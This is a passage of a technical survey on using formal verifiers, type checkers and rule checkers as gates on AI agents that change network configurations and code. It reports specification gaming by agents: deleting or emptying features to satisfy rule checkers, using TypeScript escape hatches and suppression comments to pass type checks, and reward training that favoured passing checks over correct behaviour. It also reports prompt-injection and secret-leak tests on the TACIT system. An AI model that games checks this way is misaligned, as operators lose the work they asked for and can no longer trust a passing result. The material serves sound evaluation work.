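A pass from Batfish holds only for one set of working links and one set of routes announced by neighbouring networks, both of which the user supplies. By default, Batfish also searches only the addresses and locations that seem relevant to the query, because a broader search reports violations that nobody cares about, such as a switch correctly dropping packets with a forged source address. A pass under the default settings therefore covers fewer packets than the wording of the rule suggests.

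Batfish also does not model the seconds when some routers have switched to new routes and others have not. Like other analysers, it misses congestion and bugs in the vendors' software. Krentsel, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Accessible Model-Free Verification*, give two examples from the large network they help to run. In one, a router sent an unusual but valid announcement, and another vendor's routing software crashed while reading it. In the other, two vendors' timers interacted badly after a major link failed, which led to tens of minutes of severe congestion.

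### How accurate the model is

Even for behaviour that Batfish covers, its model may differ from what the routers do. Brown and colleagues traced most such errors to behaviour that vendors do not document, and few to the commonly suspected causes, bugs and version changes in router software. For example, a configuration may require a router to apply a policy to incoming announcements but never define that policy. The vendor's manual does not explain what the router does then, but real configurations contain many such oddities.

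The developers look for these errors by building small test networks with real router software, including some configurations that deliberately depart from the recommended ones. Every day they compare the recorded behaviour with Batfish's predictions. They also check the engine that searches sets of packets against a second engine that follows one packet at a time. Brown and colleagues concede that these checks don't guarantee that the model matches reality, but argue that even a faulty model can find serious errors. This is a good defence of using Batfish to find mistakes, but a weaker one of using it to approve an agent's changes, because the mistakes it misses then take effect.

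Krentsel and colleagues, most of whom work at Google, are less satisfied with hand-written models. They surveyed 30 network engineers and interviewed ten more. Only 30% of those surveyed had tried network verification, and none of the ten interviewees was using Batfish. Among respondents who knew the tools, 74% named missing support for their protocols or features as one of the biggest obstacles. Users had filed more than 800 issues about Batfish's model and parsers in seven years. When Krentsel and colleagues gave Batfish 1,500 router configurations from production in 2025, it parsed none of them.

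The two accounts are compatible. Brown and colleagues hear few complaints about accuracy from Batfish's users, but an operator whose configurations Batfish cannot read is unlikely to become a user. A parsing failure is also less dangerous than a modeling error. If the gate rejects changes for which Batfish gives no answer, an unsupported feature only holds up the change, whereas a feature that Batfish reads but models incorrectly can let a bad change through.

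Krentsel and colleagues prefer emulating routers to modelling them. Their prototype runs the vendors' own software on emulated routers, waits until the routes settle, extracts the forwarding tables and passes them to Batfish's packet search. Emulation used to be at a disadvantage because it was slow, but *REAL* (2026) describes an emulator that handles 1,000 routers four times as fast as the best simulation. Each run still covers only one combination of failed links and outside announcements. In *Self-evolving network verifiers*, Protogeros, Schneider and Vanbever (2026) object that there are usually far too many combinations to run one by one, whereas a model in formal logic can cover them all at once. Operators currently have to choose between emulation, which is accurate but covers one situation at a time, and a formal model, which covers every situation but is less reliable.

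### What agents gain from a verifier

In *Evaluating Agentic Configuration Repair for Computer Networks*, Asadli, Hoffman and colleagues (2026) gave agents Batfish as a tool and asked them to repair broken networks. Their test set, Cornetto, has 231 scenarios built on maps of real networks. The average network has 86 routers and about 16,000 lines of configuration, and the largest has 754 routers and 200,000 lines. The 27 types of fault include a wrong number for a neighbouring network, two routers with the same address, and a filter whose first line blocks everything. A scenario can combine up to eight faults. On average the faults change less than 1% of the lines, but in the worst case they alter about half of the network's properties.

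An agent had up to 30 steps to look up the violated rules, the network map and any router's configuration, and to edit the files piece by piece. In some runs it could also call the verifier, which listed the rules that the agent's edits had restored, those still violated, and those the edits had newly violated.

The fix score is the number of restored rules divided by the total of restored, still broken and newly broken rules. The regression score is the number of newly broken rules divided by the same total. If ten rules are broken and an agent restores six of them but breaks two others, its fix score is 6/12, or 50%, and its regression score is 2/12, or about 17%.

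| Set-up | Fix score | Regression score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini, single prompt | 33.9% | 13.3% |
| GPT-5 mini, agent without verifier | 45.2% | 4.4% |
| GPT-5 mini, agent with verifier | 40.8% | 1.3% |
| GPT-5 mini, agent with verifier, all information supplied at the start | 49.1% | 1.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, agent without verifier | 18.6% | 5.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, agent with verifier | 20.0% | 2.9% |
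| Qwen3.5-9B, agent with verifier, all information supplied at the start | 14.8% | 8.3% |

GPT-5 mini's regression score fell by two thirds when it could look up files and edit in steps, before the verifier was added. The verifier then removed about 70% of the remaining score. For Qwen3.5-9B, a much smaller model, the verifier roughly halved the regressions.

The effect on repairs is less clear. GPT-5 mini's fix score dropped by 4.4 points with the verifier, and Asadli and colleagues suspect that the feedback made its edits more cautious. But a verifier need not lower the fix score. The same model had its best score, 49.1%, when it had the verifier and also received all the information at the start, which left more of its 30 steps for editing and checking. Qwen3.5-9B did worse when it received everything at once, probably because small models struggle to find the relevant lines in a long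 text. Some of these differences may be due to chance. With the verifier, GPT-5 mini scored slightly lower with 30 steps than with 20 (40.8% against 42.7%), which Asadli and colleagues attribute partly to randomness, so Qwen's gain of 1.4 points is weak evidence by itself.

In this experiment, the verifier only gave the agent feedback. An agent could still submit a configuration in which the verifier had just found errors, and if it ran out of steps, the system submitted its current configuration, so some regressions remained. A gate that ran the same check and blocked any submission with a newly broken rule would have brought the regression score to zero, regardless of the model.

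That zero would be less impressive than it sounds, because the agent's verifier and the grader used the same rules. Asadli and colleagues obtained the rules by recording which properties held in the correct configuration before they introduced the faults. The specification therefore equals the intent by construction, so the study cannot show what happens when rules are missing. The grader also relied on Batfish, so it would share any error in Batfish's model. In practice, an operator who still has a complete and correct configuration can often just reinstall it. Without one, the operator has to write the rules by hand, and few people would write down the 12,700 such properties that Cornetto's networks have on average.

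The agents also had to explain what had gone wrong, and three language models graded the explanations against the true faults. The agents repaired more than the single-prompt models but tended to get lower marks for their diagnoses, mainly because they wrongly blamed more things. An operator who chose which repairs to install based on the explanations would have been judging the agents by the part of the task they did less well.

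### Syntax checks and hidden tests

A verifier with a narrower specification gives much less help, as with the syntax checker in *An LLM-based Agentic Framework for Accessible Network Control*. The full experiment separates the effect of the checker from the effect of information about the network. The system attempted 13 requests three times each on a network of four devices, and human experts judged the results:

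| What the system had | Correct configurations |
|---|---|
| Syntax checker only | 0% |
| Description of the network in plain language, no checker | 33.3% |
| Relevant parts of the raw configuration files, with checker | 46.2% |
| Description of the network in plain language, with checker | 76.9% |

The checker was useless alone, but it more than doubled the accuracy of a system that already had information about the state of the network. Without that information, the model invented details on every request, and a syntax check still passes a well-formed file with an invented address. The errors that remained in the best set-up were of the same kind, including inconsistent addresses, devices the model had left unconfigured, and filters without the line that denies unwanted traffic. With only 13 different requests, the exact percentages are rough, but the gap between 0% and 76.9% is too large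 for that to matter.

*NetConfArena* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) came closer to operators' working conditions because its agents never saw the grader's tests. Each agent received a request in plain language and a network of emulated routers. It could run diagnostic commands such as ping, but had to decide for itself what to check and when it had finished. The grader's tests then checked how the network behaved. Liu and colleagues ran four models on 480 tasks, each with its thinking mode on and off. DeepSeek-V4-Pro with thinking off did best. It passed an average of 96.1% of the tests per task, but passed all of them on only 85.2% of the tasks.

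The results also suggest how reliable an agent's own judgement would be in place of the verifier. When DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with thinking off, judged a task complete and submitted it, the submission failed about 4% of the time. For Qwen3-8B, with thinking on, 83% of such submissions failed. The decision to submit was therefore fairly good evidence of success from DeepSeek-V4-Pro but almost worthless from Qwen3-8B. An external verifier is meant to remove this dependence on the model that proposes the changes.

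Hidden tests have gaps as well. Liu and colleagues tested for unwanted behaviour only where the request explicitly prohibited something. They concede that a configuration could pass every test and still leak routes to outsiders or cut off machines that the request did not mention. The change that locked out the payroll staff would pass tests written this way.

### When a request has two meanings

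Even a faultless verifier can check the wrong property if the operator's request is ambiguous. Brown and colleagues found that "Set A of hosts should reach set B of hosts" has at least four readings, since it could refer to all or only some of the hosts in each set. Batfish can check each reading exactly, but it cannot determine which one the operator meant.

In *Tackling Ambiguity in User Intent for LLM-based Network Configuration Synthesis*, Mondal, Bjørner and colleagues (2025) study the less obvious case of a new rule that overlaps with old ones, which remains a problem even if the model makes no mistakes. The paper builds on a 2023 study in which most of the same researchers used a verifier to correct router configurations written by a language model.

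Their example is a filter for route announcements. The router goes through the rules in order and applies the first one that matches:

1. Deny every route that originates in network 32.
2. Deny routes to certain listed address ranges.
3. Permit routes with a local preference of 300.

The router denies everything else. The user now asks for a rule that permits routes in the range 100.0.0.0/16 tagged 300:3 and sets their metric, a number used to compare routes, to 55. A language model writes the rule and a short specification. The user reads and confirms the specification, and Batfish verifies that the rule satisfies it.

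The new rule's position in the list also affects what the router does. A route in the requested range that carries the right tag and originates in network 32 matches both the new rule and the first old one. If the new rule is at the top, the router permits this route and sets its metric to 55. If it is at the bottom, the router denies the route, as it did before. The new rule is correct in both cases, and the request doesn't specify which filter the user wants.

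The prototype, Clarify, uses Batfish to compare the two filters and find a route that they handle differently. The user sees this route with both outcomes and chooses the correct one. A longer filter may have many possible positions for the new rule, but each answer can rule out half of them, so a rule that overlaps with 100 old ones would need at most seven questions. Each question is about a single route, which an engineer can judge without writing formal logic.

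Overlaps of this kind are common. Mondal and colleagues found conflicting rules in 69 of 237 packet filters in a large cloud provider's network, and 48 of those had more than 20 conflicts. On a university campus, 37.7% of 11,088 packet filters had conflicts. That share falls to 18.6% when cases in which one rule covers everything the other does are excluded. Engineers often write such rules on purpose, for example by following a specific permission with a general ban. Overlaps were less common in route filters, occurring in 140 of 800 in the cloud network and 2 of 169 on the campus.

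There is little evidence that Clarify itself works. The prototype can place a rule only at the top or bottom of a filter, and Mondal and colleagues call their paper a toy demonstration. They tested the prototype on three routers in an invented network. GPT-4 wrote every rule correctly on the first attempt, and the user had to answer 17 questions.

The method closes part of the specification gap. It works when the system can compute two candidate changes and find a case where they behave differently, and it depends on the user giving the right answer. It produces no questions about requirements that neither candidate touches. A broader version could compare the network before and after each change. In the payroll example, the engineer would have seen at once that a staff packet used to arrive and no longer does. But a large edit changes how the network treats very many packets. Brown and colleagues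 found it hard to show users the full set of packets that violated a rule without overwhelming them.

### Models that help to write the verifier

Language models could also write the models of routers, if writing them by hand is the bottleneck. Hè describes TypoNet, a system in which a language model translates a network's records into logical rules and a solver does all the reasoning. One such rule is that an interface is down if the interface at the other end of its link is down. A component named the Detractor then searches the evidence, such as reachability measurements, for a case that contradicts the proposed rule. If it finds one, the language model repairs the rule, and the process repeats until a full pass finds no new contradictions.

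On an emulated network of 515 devices, this took three hours and cost $18.60. It produced 128 rules, after the Detractor had raised 214 counterexamples. The model wrote all but seven of the rules. They agreed with 97.4% of the network behaviour that Hè had held back for testing. Without the Detractor, agreement was only 41%, because the model produced plausible but vacuous rules, which applied to no state the network was ever in. Hè also planted 50 wrong rules, made by altering correct ones, and the Detractor caught 48. On a second network of 1,191 devices, 118 of the 128 rules worked unchanged.

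The solver can use the finished rules to predict what a change will do. In one example, an operator plans to take an interface out of service. The solver derives that video traffic will move to an overloaded backup link and degrade, while control traffic, which has no backup, will lose its connection. This query chains 23 rules across 11 hops. Each of the four queries that Hè tried takes at most 34 milliseconds. A language model given the same facts and one attempt at each query got only the simplest right.

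These are good results for a translation that no expert wrote, but the remaining 2.6% matters more for a gate than for a diagnostic tool. An agent that keeps revising a change until it passes may settle on one that passes only because the rules are wrong. The planted errors were also an easy test in one respect, because each distorted a rule that the evidence already supported. The most dangerous error would concern behaviour for which there is no evidence. All the evidence also came from emulation. Hè adds that a live network changes constantly, and considers an outdated model worse than none, since it can certify a property that the network no longer has.

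Protogeros and colleagues also have AI agents do the modelling, but they start from an existing 3,000-line verifier and let a coding agent add the features it lacks. Trusted reference software computes what the routers would do in a given situation, and each situation becomes a test. The verifier's model must allow the routes that the reference software computed, because a verifier that excludes real behaviour can pass a faulty configuration. It must also allow no other routes, or the verifier will reject good configurations because of behaviour that can't occur. If the model fails either requirement, the coding agent receives the case and edits the code. A second agent reads the code and invents new tests.

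Two versions of the coding agent, running on different Claude models, each added three features at $19 to $42 per feature. All six runs ended in full agreement with the reference on 544 to 648 tests. In five of the six, the second agent had found new failures after the verifier passed its first set of tests. One failure concerned the order in which a router compares two equally good routes. The coding agents had followed the published internet standard, but real router software uses a different order, which only the counterexamples revealed.

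Protogeros and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure how much the second agent left untried, but they point out that hand-written verifiers also come without proofs. For two of the three features, the reference was Batfish rather than real router software, so the new code would have reproduced any mistakes Batfish makes there. The tests also did not measure speed. Two of the finished verifiers gave the same answers, but on a network of 18 routers one needed 0.16 seconds and the other had not finished after 20 minutes. When given a general instruction to make the slow one scale, the agent cut its time to 0.4 seconds.

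Both systems put a language model's work back into the trusted computing base. Hè treats only the evidence, the emulated network and the solver as trusted, on the grounds that a rule has no weight until evidence supports it. That is fair for behaviour the evidence covers. For other behaviour, a wrong rule can remain because nothing contradicts it, and the verdict then depends on the model that wrote the rule.

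### Checks after a change takes effect

The most direct way to find out what real routers do with a change is to install it and observe the result. This check needs no model of the routers, and it can reveal vendor bugs that an analyser would miss. But a bad change takes effect before the check can detect it, so the check can only limit the damage.

*Can AI Agents Deliver Verifiable Network-Wide Outcomes Across Authority Boundaries?* tests this approach with a prototype named EvidenceNet, in which each agent controls only one router. The operator writes a contract that lists the observations needed to call a job complete. For example, if two routers should become neighbours, each must list the other. Trusted software then collects every observation from the right router and discards any that are older than the latest change.

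Of 45 replayed jobs, 32 left the network in the intended state. EvidenceNet accepted all 32 and none of the other 13. A comparison system that had only the record of the agents' commands and their immediate results accepted none of the 45, because a router accepting a command does not show how the command affected the rest of the network.

A second experiment used 27 sets of observations that looked satisfactory but came from the wrong router, contained a swapped record, or predated a fault. EvidenceNet rejected all 27, while a check that considered only their content accepted them all. In nine of these cases, the network had broken since the observation.

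EvidenceNet's additional judge, a language model, provided no measurable benefit. The researchers altered 24 sets of observations to introduce four kinds of defect that the fixed checks did not cover, such as an observation that a later one contradicted. Two different models accepted all 24 sets in each of three repetitions. A small program with fixed rules rejected all 24, but the researchers had written it for these four kinds of defect, so this result is weak evidence that it would catch unforeseen ones.

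When a check failed, the agents could use the observations to attempt one repair. They fixed all nine faulty networks in the test with this option, and none recovered without it. Each fault affected a single router, but every repair sent commands to all three routers. The contract had no rule against unnecessary changes, so EvidenceNet accepted these repairs as complete.

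## Experiments with type checkers and project-rule checkers

Programs are harder to specify than networks, since few teams could write down everything a program should do. For a type checker, programmers only need to specify in the code what kind of data each function takes and returns. A project-rule checker adds rules that a team sets for its own code, such as which parts of the program may use which others. Both checkers help agents produce code that passes, but agents can also pass by switching off a check or deleting the code that breaks a rule.

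### What a type checker proves

Suppose a bank's program has a function `transfer(from, to, amount)`, whose first two arguments both have the type `Account`. A customer should pay a shop, but an agent writes `transfer(shop, customer, 50)`. Both arguments are accounts, so the call passes the type check and the shop pays the customer. If the programmer declares two distinct types, `Payer` and `Payee`, and the function requires one of each in that order, the compiler rejects the swapped call. The new types put part of the programmer's intent into the specification, but the agent could still label the wrong account as the payer or transfer 5,000 instead of 50.

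A type system is sound if no program that passes the check can apply an operation to the wrong kind of data when it runs. Rust's guarantee also covers memory. *Generative Compilation* (Mündler-Sasahara, Venev and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a function that keeps a reference to the header of a message, deletes the header from the message, and then reads the reference. Similar code in C would compile and read whatever now occupies that memory. Rust rejects the function because a program may hold either shared read-only references to a value or a single reference that can change it, but not both at once.

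TypeScript, which adds types to JavaScript, is unsound by design. Its designers let the checker miss some type errors so that programmers could keep writing ordinary JavaScript. For example, TypeScript treats a list of dogs as a list of animals, so a function may add a cat to it, and the program crashes when it later calls `bark()` on every item. The type `any` weakens the check further because it is compatible with almost everything. The compiler rejects text used as a number, but accepts it if the text first passes through a variable of type `any`.

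TypeScript has several escape hatches besides `any`. A type assertion makes the compiler treat a value as having a given type, a non-null assertion makes it treat a value as present, and certain comments suppress the error on the next line. Rust's `unsafe` blocks are also escape hatches, as are assumptions that program verifiers accept without proof. Programmers need these features for correct code that the checker cannot verify, but an agent can use them to get incorrect code past the checker.

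### Checks during generation

Language models write code in tokens, which are fragments of a few characters. *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* (Mündler, He and colleagues, 2025) presents a checker that examines the unfinished program after each token and determines whether any continuation could still have correct types. If none could, the system discards the token and draws another. In one example, a model has written `parseInt(num`, where `num` is a number but `parseInt` requires text. Without the checker, the model closes the call and the program fails to compile. The checker searches for operations that turn a number into text and steers the model to `num.toString()`.

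The experiments used six open-weight models on TypeScript versions of HumanEval and MBPP. When the models wrote functions from scratch, the method removed 75.3% of compile errors on HumanEval and 52.1% on MBPP. A perfect syntax check would have removed only about 9% and 5%, because nearly all the errors were type errors.

The share of programs that passed the unit tests rose much less. The relative gain was 3.5% for writing functions, 5.0% for translating them from Python, and 37% for repairing programs that had failed to compile. Most of the models' wrong programs already had correct types, so the type check had nothing to fix. Without the constraint, for instance, about 20% of Qwen2.5 32B's programs failed the HumanEval tests, but fewer than 3% failed to compile. The constraint raised its pass rate from 79.6% to 81.8%.

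Even these gains depend on how Mündler and colleagues used the checker, which supports only part of TypeScript. To estimate the effect of a full version, they let each model write freely and applied the constraint only if the program did not compile. Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation*, repeated the experiment with the same six models but kept the constraint on throughout. In nearly every comparison, the models produced more correct programs without the constraint. At the least random setting, Qwen2.5 32B solved 82.3% of HumanEval tasks without the constraint and 72.3% with it.

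The cause was incompleteness. The constraint rejected 982 of the 4,231 programs by Gemma 2 2B that the TypeScript compiler accepted. In one of them, the model called a function `isPalindrome` that it defined further down the file, which TypeScript allows but the constraint does not. With the constraint on, the checker blocked the rest of the name after the model had written `is`, so the model continued with `isNaN`, a built-in function that tests for something else. The new program had correct types but did the wrong thing. *Learning to Guarantee Type Correctness in Code Generation through Type-Guided Program Synthesis* (2025) makes the same objection, that such constraints can move a model from an ill-typed wrong program to a well-typed wrong one. In the trust formula, a false rejection only lowers the pass rate of correct proposals, but here it can also replace a correct proposal with a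 wrong one that passes.

Biagiola and colleagues then tried a complete syntax checker for the configuration language TOML. It raised Gemma 2 2B's rate of exactly correct files from 31.3% to 48.1%, but made no difference to Qwen3-Coder-Next 80B, which rarely makes syntax errors. A restriction that looks harmless can also force a model to write code very different from what it has learned to write. When they changed the checker to forbid the optional space before an equals sign, Qwen3-Coder-Next's rate fell from 62.5% to 1.9%.

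Biagiola and colleagues also trained two models to satisfy the incomplete TypeScript constraint, with a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. After training, the HumanEval programs that Gemma 2 2B wrote without the constraint compiled more often (97.9%, up from 91.8%) but passed the unit tests less often (32.8%, down from 35.7%). They attribute the drop to a reward that favoured correct types over correct behaviour.

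### Compiler feedback

A simpler method is to let the model finish, run the ordinary compiler and return its error messages. Kjellberg, Staron and Fotrousi (2026), in *From LLMs to Agents in Programming*, gave 16 models up to five attempts at each of 699 programming tasks in C. The feedback raised the share of programs that compiled by 5.3 to 79.4 percentage points, depending on the model. The programs' similarity to reference solutions hardly changed, which Kjellberg and colleagues take as a sign that the models fixed errors without altering what the programs did. But the researchers did not run the programs on test cases, and a program can closely resemble a correct one and still be wrong. The study is therefore good evidence that compiler feedback helps programs compile, but it provides little evidence about whether they work.

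Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues give the model compiler errors while it is still writing the code. Their system completes the unfinished program with placeholders that fit any type, passes it to the standard Rust compiler, and returns any error that the code written so far makes unavoidable. In the message-header example, the model receives the error four and a half lines before the end of the function. Unlike type-constrained decoding, the method works with commercial models whose token probabilities are not available.

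The researchers tested seven models on translating C into Rust and on using recently changed libraries. In most combinations of model and task, giving feedback early rather than at the end led to fewer programs that failed to compile and more that worked. They designed the placeholders so that the compiler never rejects a beginning that could still become a valid program. They proved this in Lean for a small formal model of Rust, but argued it only informally for the full language. An error in the placeholders could mislead the model but could not let an invalid program through, because the compiler still checks the finished version.

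### How often agents use escape hatches

*Mining Type Constructs Using Patterns in AI-Generated Code* (Lee, Hassan and Hindle, 2026) compares how often AI agents and people bypass type checks in real TypeScript projects, using 545 type-related pull requests (changes submitted for review) by agents and 269 by people. The agents added `any` 2.16 times per pull request on average, and people 0.24 times. Agents also used more type assertions and non-null assertions. The ninefold difference in `any` is hard to interpret precisely because the averages are per pull request rather than per line of code, and agents may get different tasks. Results also varied by agent, and GitHub Copilot removed `any` more often than it added it.

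Projects accepted 45.8% of the agents' pull requests but only 25.3% of people's. Lee and colleagues found this surprising and warn that type problems may be building up unnoticed. However, projects rejected 42.6% of the agents' pull requests and only 2.6% of people's, so most of people's pull requests had apparently received no decision. Of the pull requests that projects decided on, they accepted about 52% of the agents' and 91% of people's. The acceptance rates are therefore poor evidence that reviewers overlook the agents' escape hatches.

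*AgenticTyper* (Pohle, 2026) describes a system in which agents add types to old JavaScript code without changing what it does. TypeScript's types disappear when the compiler translates a program into JavaScript, so adding types alone should leave the translated code the same. After every edit, the system translates the file, compares the result with a translation of the original, and alerts the agent if they differ. This check needs no test suite, and because it compares the code itself, a match means the program behaves the same for every input.

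On two company codebases totalling 81,000 lines, the agents dealt with all 633 initial type errors in 20 minutes for $25, a job that had previously taken an experienced developer a full day. They suppressed many of the errors instead of fixing them, leaving 409 comments that tell the compiler to expect an error. Pohle judged 383 of these comments necessary because a real fix would have changed the program's behaviour. Where an error pointed to a bug, the comment marked it for a person to review. The compiler then reported no errors, so an operator who checked only the error count might think the code was clean.

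Pohle has so far tested only the first of three planned phases. The third phase turns on strict checking, which often requires changes to the code itself. The comparison cannot be used to distinguish safe changes from harmful ones, so that phase will depend on tests or manual review.

### Fixing a violation or deleting the feature

Type checkers don't cover the rules of a particular project, for example that the code that stores data must not depend on the code that serves web pages, or that every new command must come with a test. *Fixed or Deleted?* (Wynter, 2026) tested whether agents repair violations of such rules better when an external checker points them out. Wynter's own company sells the checker, CodeAssure.

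Wynter prepared 30 pull requests, each adding a small feature, for ten open-source projects in five programming languages. Twenty-five contained a total of 31 planted defects, and the other five were correct. Three Claude models each worked on every pull request five times in each of three set-ups, for a total of 1,350 runs. In the first, the agent worked alone, with an instruction to review the change and fix any problems. In the second, it received CodeAssure's findings, which gave the location of each violation and the goal of the repair, and a warning if it removed a file that the pull request had added. The third omitted the warning.

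A repair counted only if the defect was gone, the code compiled and the feature was still there. Each row below covers 125 runs on the defective pull requests:

| Model | Set-up | Repaired | Feature removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | Alone | 26% | 13 runs |
| Haiku 4.5 | Checker, no deletion check | 54% | 19 runs |
| Haiku 4.5 | Full checker | 69% | 7 runs |
| Sonnet 5.5 | Alone | 46% | 31 runs |
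| Sonnet 5.5 | Checker, no deletion check | 70% | 29 runs |
| Sonnet 5.5 | Full checker | 90% | 2 runs |
| Fable 5.1 | Alone | 45% | 44 runs |
| Fable 5.1 | Checker, no deletion check | 85% | 17 runs |
| Fable 5.1 | Full checker | 93% | 0 runs |

The largest model, Fable, repaired no more than the medium one when it worked alone, and it removed the feature most often. Deleting a new file that breaks a rule does fix "any problems" the change introduced, but it is specification gaming, which means satisfying a specification as written while missing its purpose. Fable would have scored 80% instead of 45% if a repair had only needed to remove the defect.

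The third set-up isolates the effect of the deletion check. Without it, the other findings barely reduced deletions by Sonnet and did not reduce those by Haiku. Adding it raised the repair rate by 15 points for Haiku and 21 for Sonnet. Fable's gain of 8 points is small enough to be due to chance, partly because some of the code it rewrote instead of deleting did not compile. A compiler would have caught those errors, but the agents did not have one in this experiment.

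The deletion check only partly solved the problem, since it detects only missing files. In eight runs with the full checker, agents satisfied a layering rule in Python by deleting the new validation code from a file they kept. In another run, the agent emptied the file instead of deleting it.

An incomplete list of findings can also make an agent do worse. One pull request broke four calls to a function, and CodeAssure reported only one of them. In four of five runs, Haiku fixed that call and stopped, although it had repaired all four calls every time without the findings. The larger models repaired all four with or without the findings.

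There are several reasons not to expect gains as large elsewhere. CodeAssure was configured with the types of rule that Wynter had broken on purpose, and it detected all 31 defects, at least in part. Nine free analysis tools without project rules detected eight. The comparison shows the value of machine-readable rules, which someone has to write first. Agents with the checker also had different instructions and could take a second session. The same team built the checker and the scoring program, and Wynter ran none of the projects' own tests, so some "repaired" features may not work. But the removals by agents working alone did not depend on the checker, and they are easy to confirm from the files.

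Sonnet with the full checker repaired twice as many changes as Fable alone, and cost an average of $0.17 per change, compared with $0.91 for Fable. A review by GitHub Copilot, a model judge that had not been given the rules, did not significantly change the repair rates of Haiku and Sonnet.

On the five correct pull requests, agents without the checker changed the code in 66 of 75 runs, and in five of those runs Fable deleted the feature. Agents with the checker changed nothing, but the checker itself may explain little of this difference, because these agents were told to fix its findings and it reported none.

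### Types that limit what an agent may do

Types can also restrict an agent's actions. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes TACIT, a system in which an agent writes short Scala 3 programs instead of calling tools directly. Only programs that pass the compiler's checks can run.

The check relies on capabilities, values that give a program access to something, such as a folder or the network. A program cannot create a capability for itself, and the type of every function records which capabilities it may use. A function with none is pure, so it can calculate but cannot write to a file or send a message. TACIT can also grant temporary access by opening a folder for one block of code, and the compiler rejects any attempt to carry that access out of the block.

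Secret data arrive in a wrapper of type `Classified`. The agent's code can process the contents only by passing a pure function to the wrapper, and the result stays wrapped. For example, if the agent's program adds up the salaries in a classified payroll file and prints the total, the user's terminal shows the number, but the agent receives only asterisks. If the function copied the salaries into an ordinary file, its type would include the capability to write to that file, and the program would not compile. The purity requirement is a stricter substitute for noninterference.

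Agents' programs must compile in a "safe mode" that bans unchecked type conversions, annotations that turn off checks, and reflection (a program's ability to inspect and manipulate its own parts while it runs), because these features would let programs bypass the scheme's protections. The trusted computing base excludes the agent's model but still includes the Scala compiler, the library that connects programs to the outside world, and the software that runs them. Capability tracking is still an experimental feature of the compiler. For tasks that need a language model to read the secrets, TACIT can use a separate, trusted model, whose answers also stay wrapped.

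Odersky and colleagues tested whether agents would leak passwords and other secrets from a software project. They combined 12 ordinary tasks with 10 prompt injections (instructions hidden in text that the agent reads) and added 11 requests in which the user asked for secrets outright or under a pretext. With the wrapper, neither of two models leaked anything in 131 trials. Without it, Claude Sonnet 4.6 leaked secrets in 2 trials and MiniMax M2.5 in 11, including 8 of the 11 direct requests. The strong claim held for this one property, since the wrapper produced the same result for both models despite their different leak rates without it. The agents still completed 99.2% and 90.0% of their ordinary tasks. On AgentDojo, an established set of prompt-injection tests, TACIT blocked all attacks but one.

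Writing typed programs did little harm to the agents' performance. On simulated customer-service tasks, three models scored 0.8 to 3.7 points higher with TACIT than with ordinary tool calls. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software problems, MiniMax M2.5 solved 41.7% with TACIT and 43.3% without it.

Odersky and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee has limits. A program could reveal a secret through its running time. If the agent has permission to start an outside program, the types do not restrict what that program does, so safety depends on which commands the operator allowed. The types also do not check whether the agent uses its permissions correctly. The best model in the simulated airline tests still failed 39% of its tasks. In those tests, the function that cancels a booking takes the reservation number as ordinary text, so a call that cancels the wrong customer's flight compiles,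 just like the transfer with the swapped accounts.

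## Experiments with program verifiers and with models trained against them

A program verifier checks whether what a program computes meets a specification for every possible input. If the specification states how much each balance must change, the verifier can catch a payment of 5,000 that should have been 50. A type checker would miss this error because both amounts are numbers. Most of the experiments below use either Dafny, a programming language with its own verifier, or Verus, which checks Rust programs. Models have become good at writing code that these tools accept. Some of that code is useless, usually because the specification requires too little, and training a model on the verifier's results can make such code more common.

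### How a program becomes a set of formulas

In both tools, a function's specification is a contract with two parts. Its preconditions, which follow the keyword `requires`, restrict the inputs. Its postconditions, which follow `ensures`, state what must be true of the result. *SpecRL* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a function that finds the largest number in a list. The function takes the first number as its candidate *m*, goes through the list, and replaces *m* with any number it meets that is at least as large. The contract requires a non-empty list and ensures that *m* is at least as large as every number in it.

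Lists can have any length, so the verifier cannot follow the loop pass by pass. Instead, the programmer or the model supplies a loop invariant, a statement that stays true from one pass to the next. Here the invariant is that *m* is at least as large as each of the first *i* numbers, where *i* is how many the loop has examined. The verifier then generates logical formulas known as verification conditions or proof obligations, including these:

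- The invariant holds before the first pass, when *i* is 0 and there is nothing to compare.
- If the invariant holds before a pass, it also holds after it.
- When the loop ends, *i* equals the length of the list, and the invariant implies the postcondition.

Other conditions state that the program never reads past the end of the list and that the loop eventually stops.

For each condition, an SMT solver searches for a counterexample. To check that a pass preserves the invariant, for instance, it looks for a list, a position and a value of *m* for which the invariant holds before the pass but not after it. If the solver proves that no counterexample exists, the condition holds. If it finds one, returns "unknown" or runs out of time, the verifier rejects the program. The solver is part of the trusted computing base, so a bug in it could make the verifier accept a false condition.

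A rejection often means only that the solver needs more help. *SCHWARZ* (Ke, Wu and Li, 2026) describes a C program whose final assertion was true, but every solver tested timed out on it. The proof succeeded after an agent added an intermediate step showing that none of the multiplications and additions could overflow. Writing such steps and invariants takes most of the effort in verification. A model can safely write them because the verifier checks each one, and a bad one leads only to a rejection.

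### A sorting routine that returns nothing

Suppose a contract requires only that a sorting function return a sorted list, in which no number is greater than the next. A function that ignores its input and returns the empty list satisfies this contract, since an empty list has no two numbers in the wrong order, so the verifier correctly accepts it.

Requiring the output to have the same length as the input does not help much, because a list of zeros would pass. If the contract instead requires the same set of values, the function could turn 2, 1, 2 into 1, 2. Requiring the output to be a rearrangement of the input, with every value appearing as often as before, rules out both errors. For whole numbers, only one list is both sorted and a rearrangement of the input, so this contract determines the output. It does not limit how long the function takes to run. If the list held payroll records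 sorted by salary, the contract would also not determine the order of employees who earn the same.

### Success rates and who wrote the specifications

*A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) defines "vericoding" as writing code and a proof of its correctness from a formal specification. Models solved 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. The Dafny figure includes every task that at least one of several models solved. Claude Opus 4.1 alone solved 67.5% of the Dafny tasks, as Tan reports in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026).

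Some of the specifications came from existing collections of verified programs. Language models wrote others from programming exercises and library manuals, and translated many from one verification language to another. A language model then compared the translations with their sources, and the researchers inspected a random sample by hand. They found a handful of specifications that a trivial program could satisfy, some because the translation was poor and others because the human authors had left something out.

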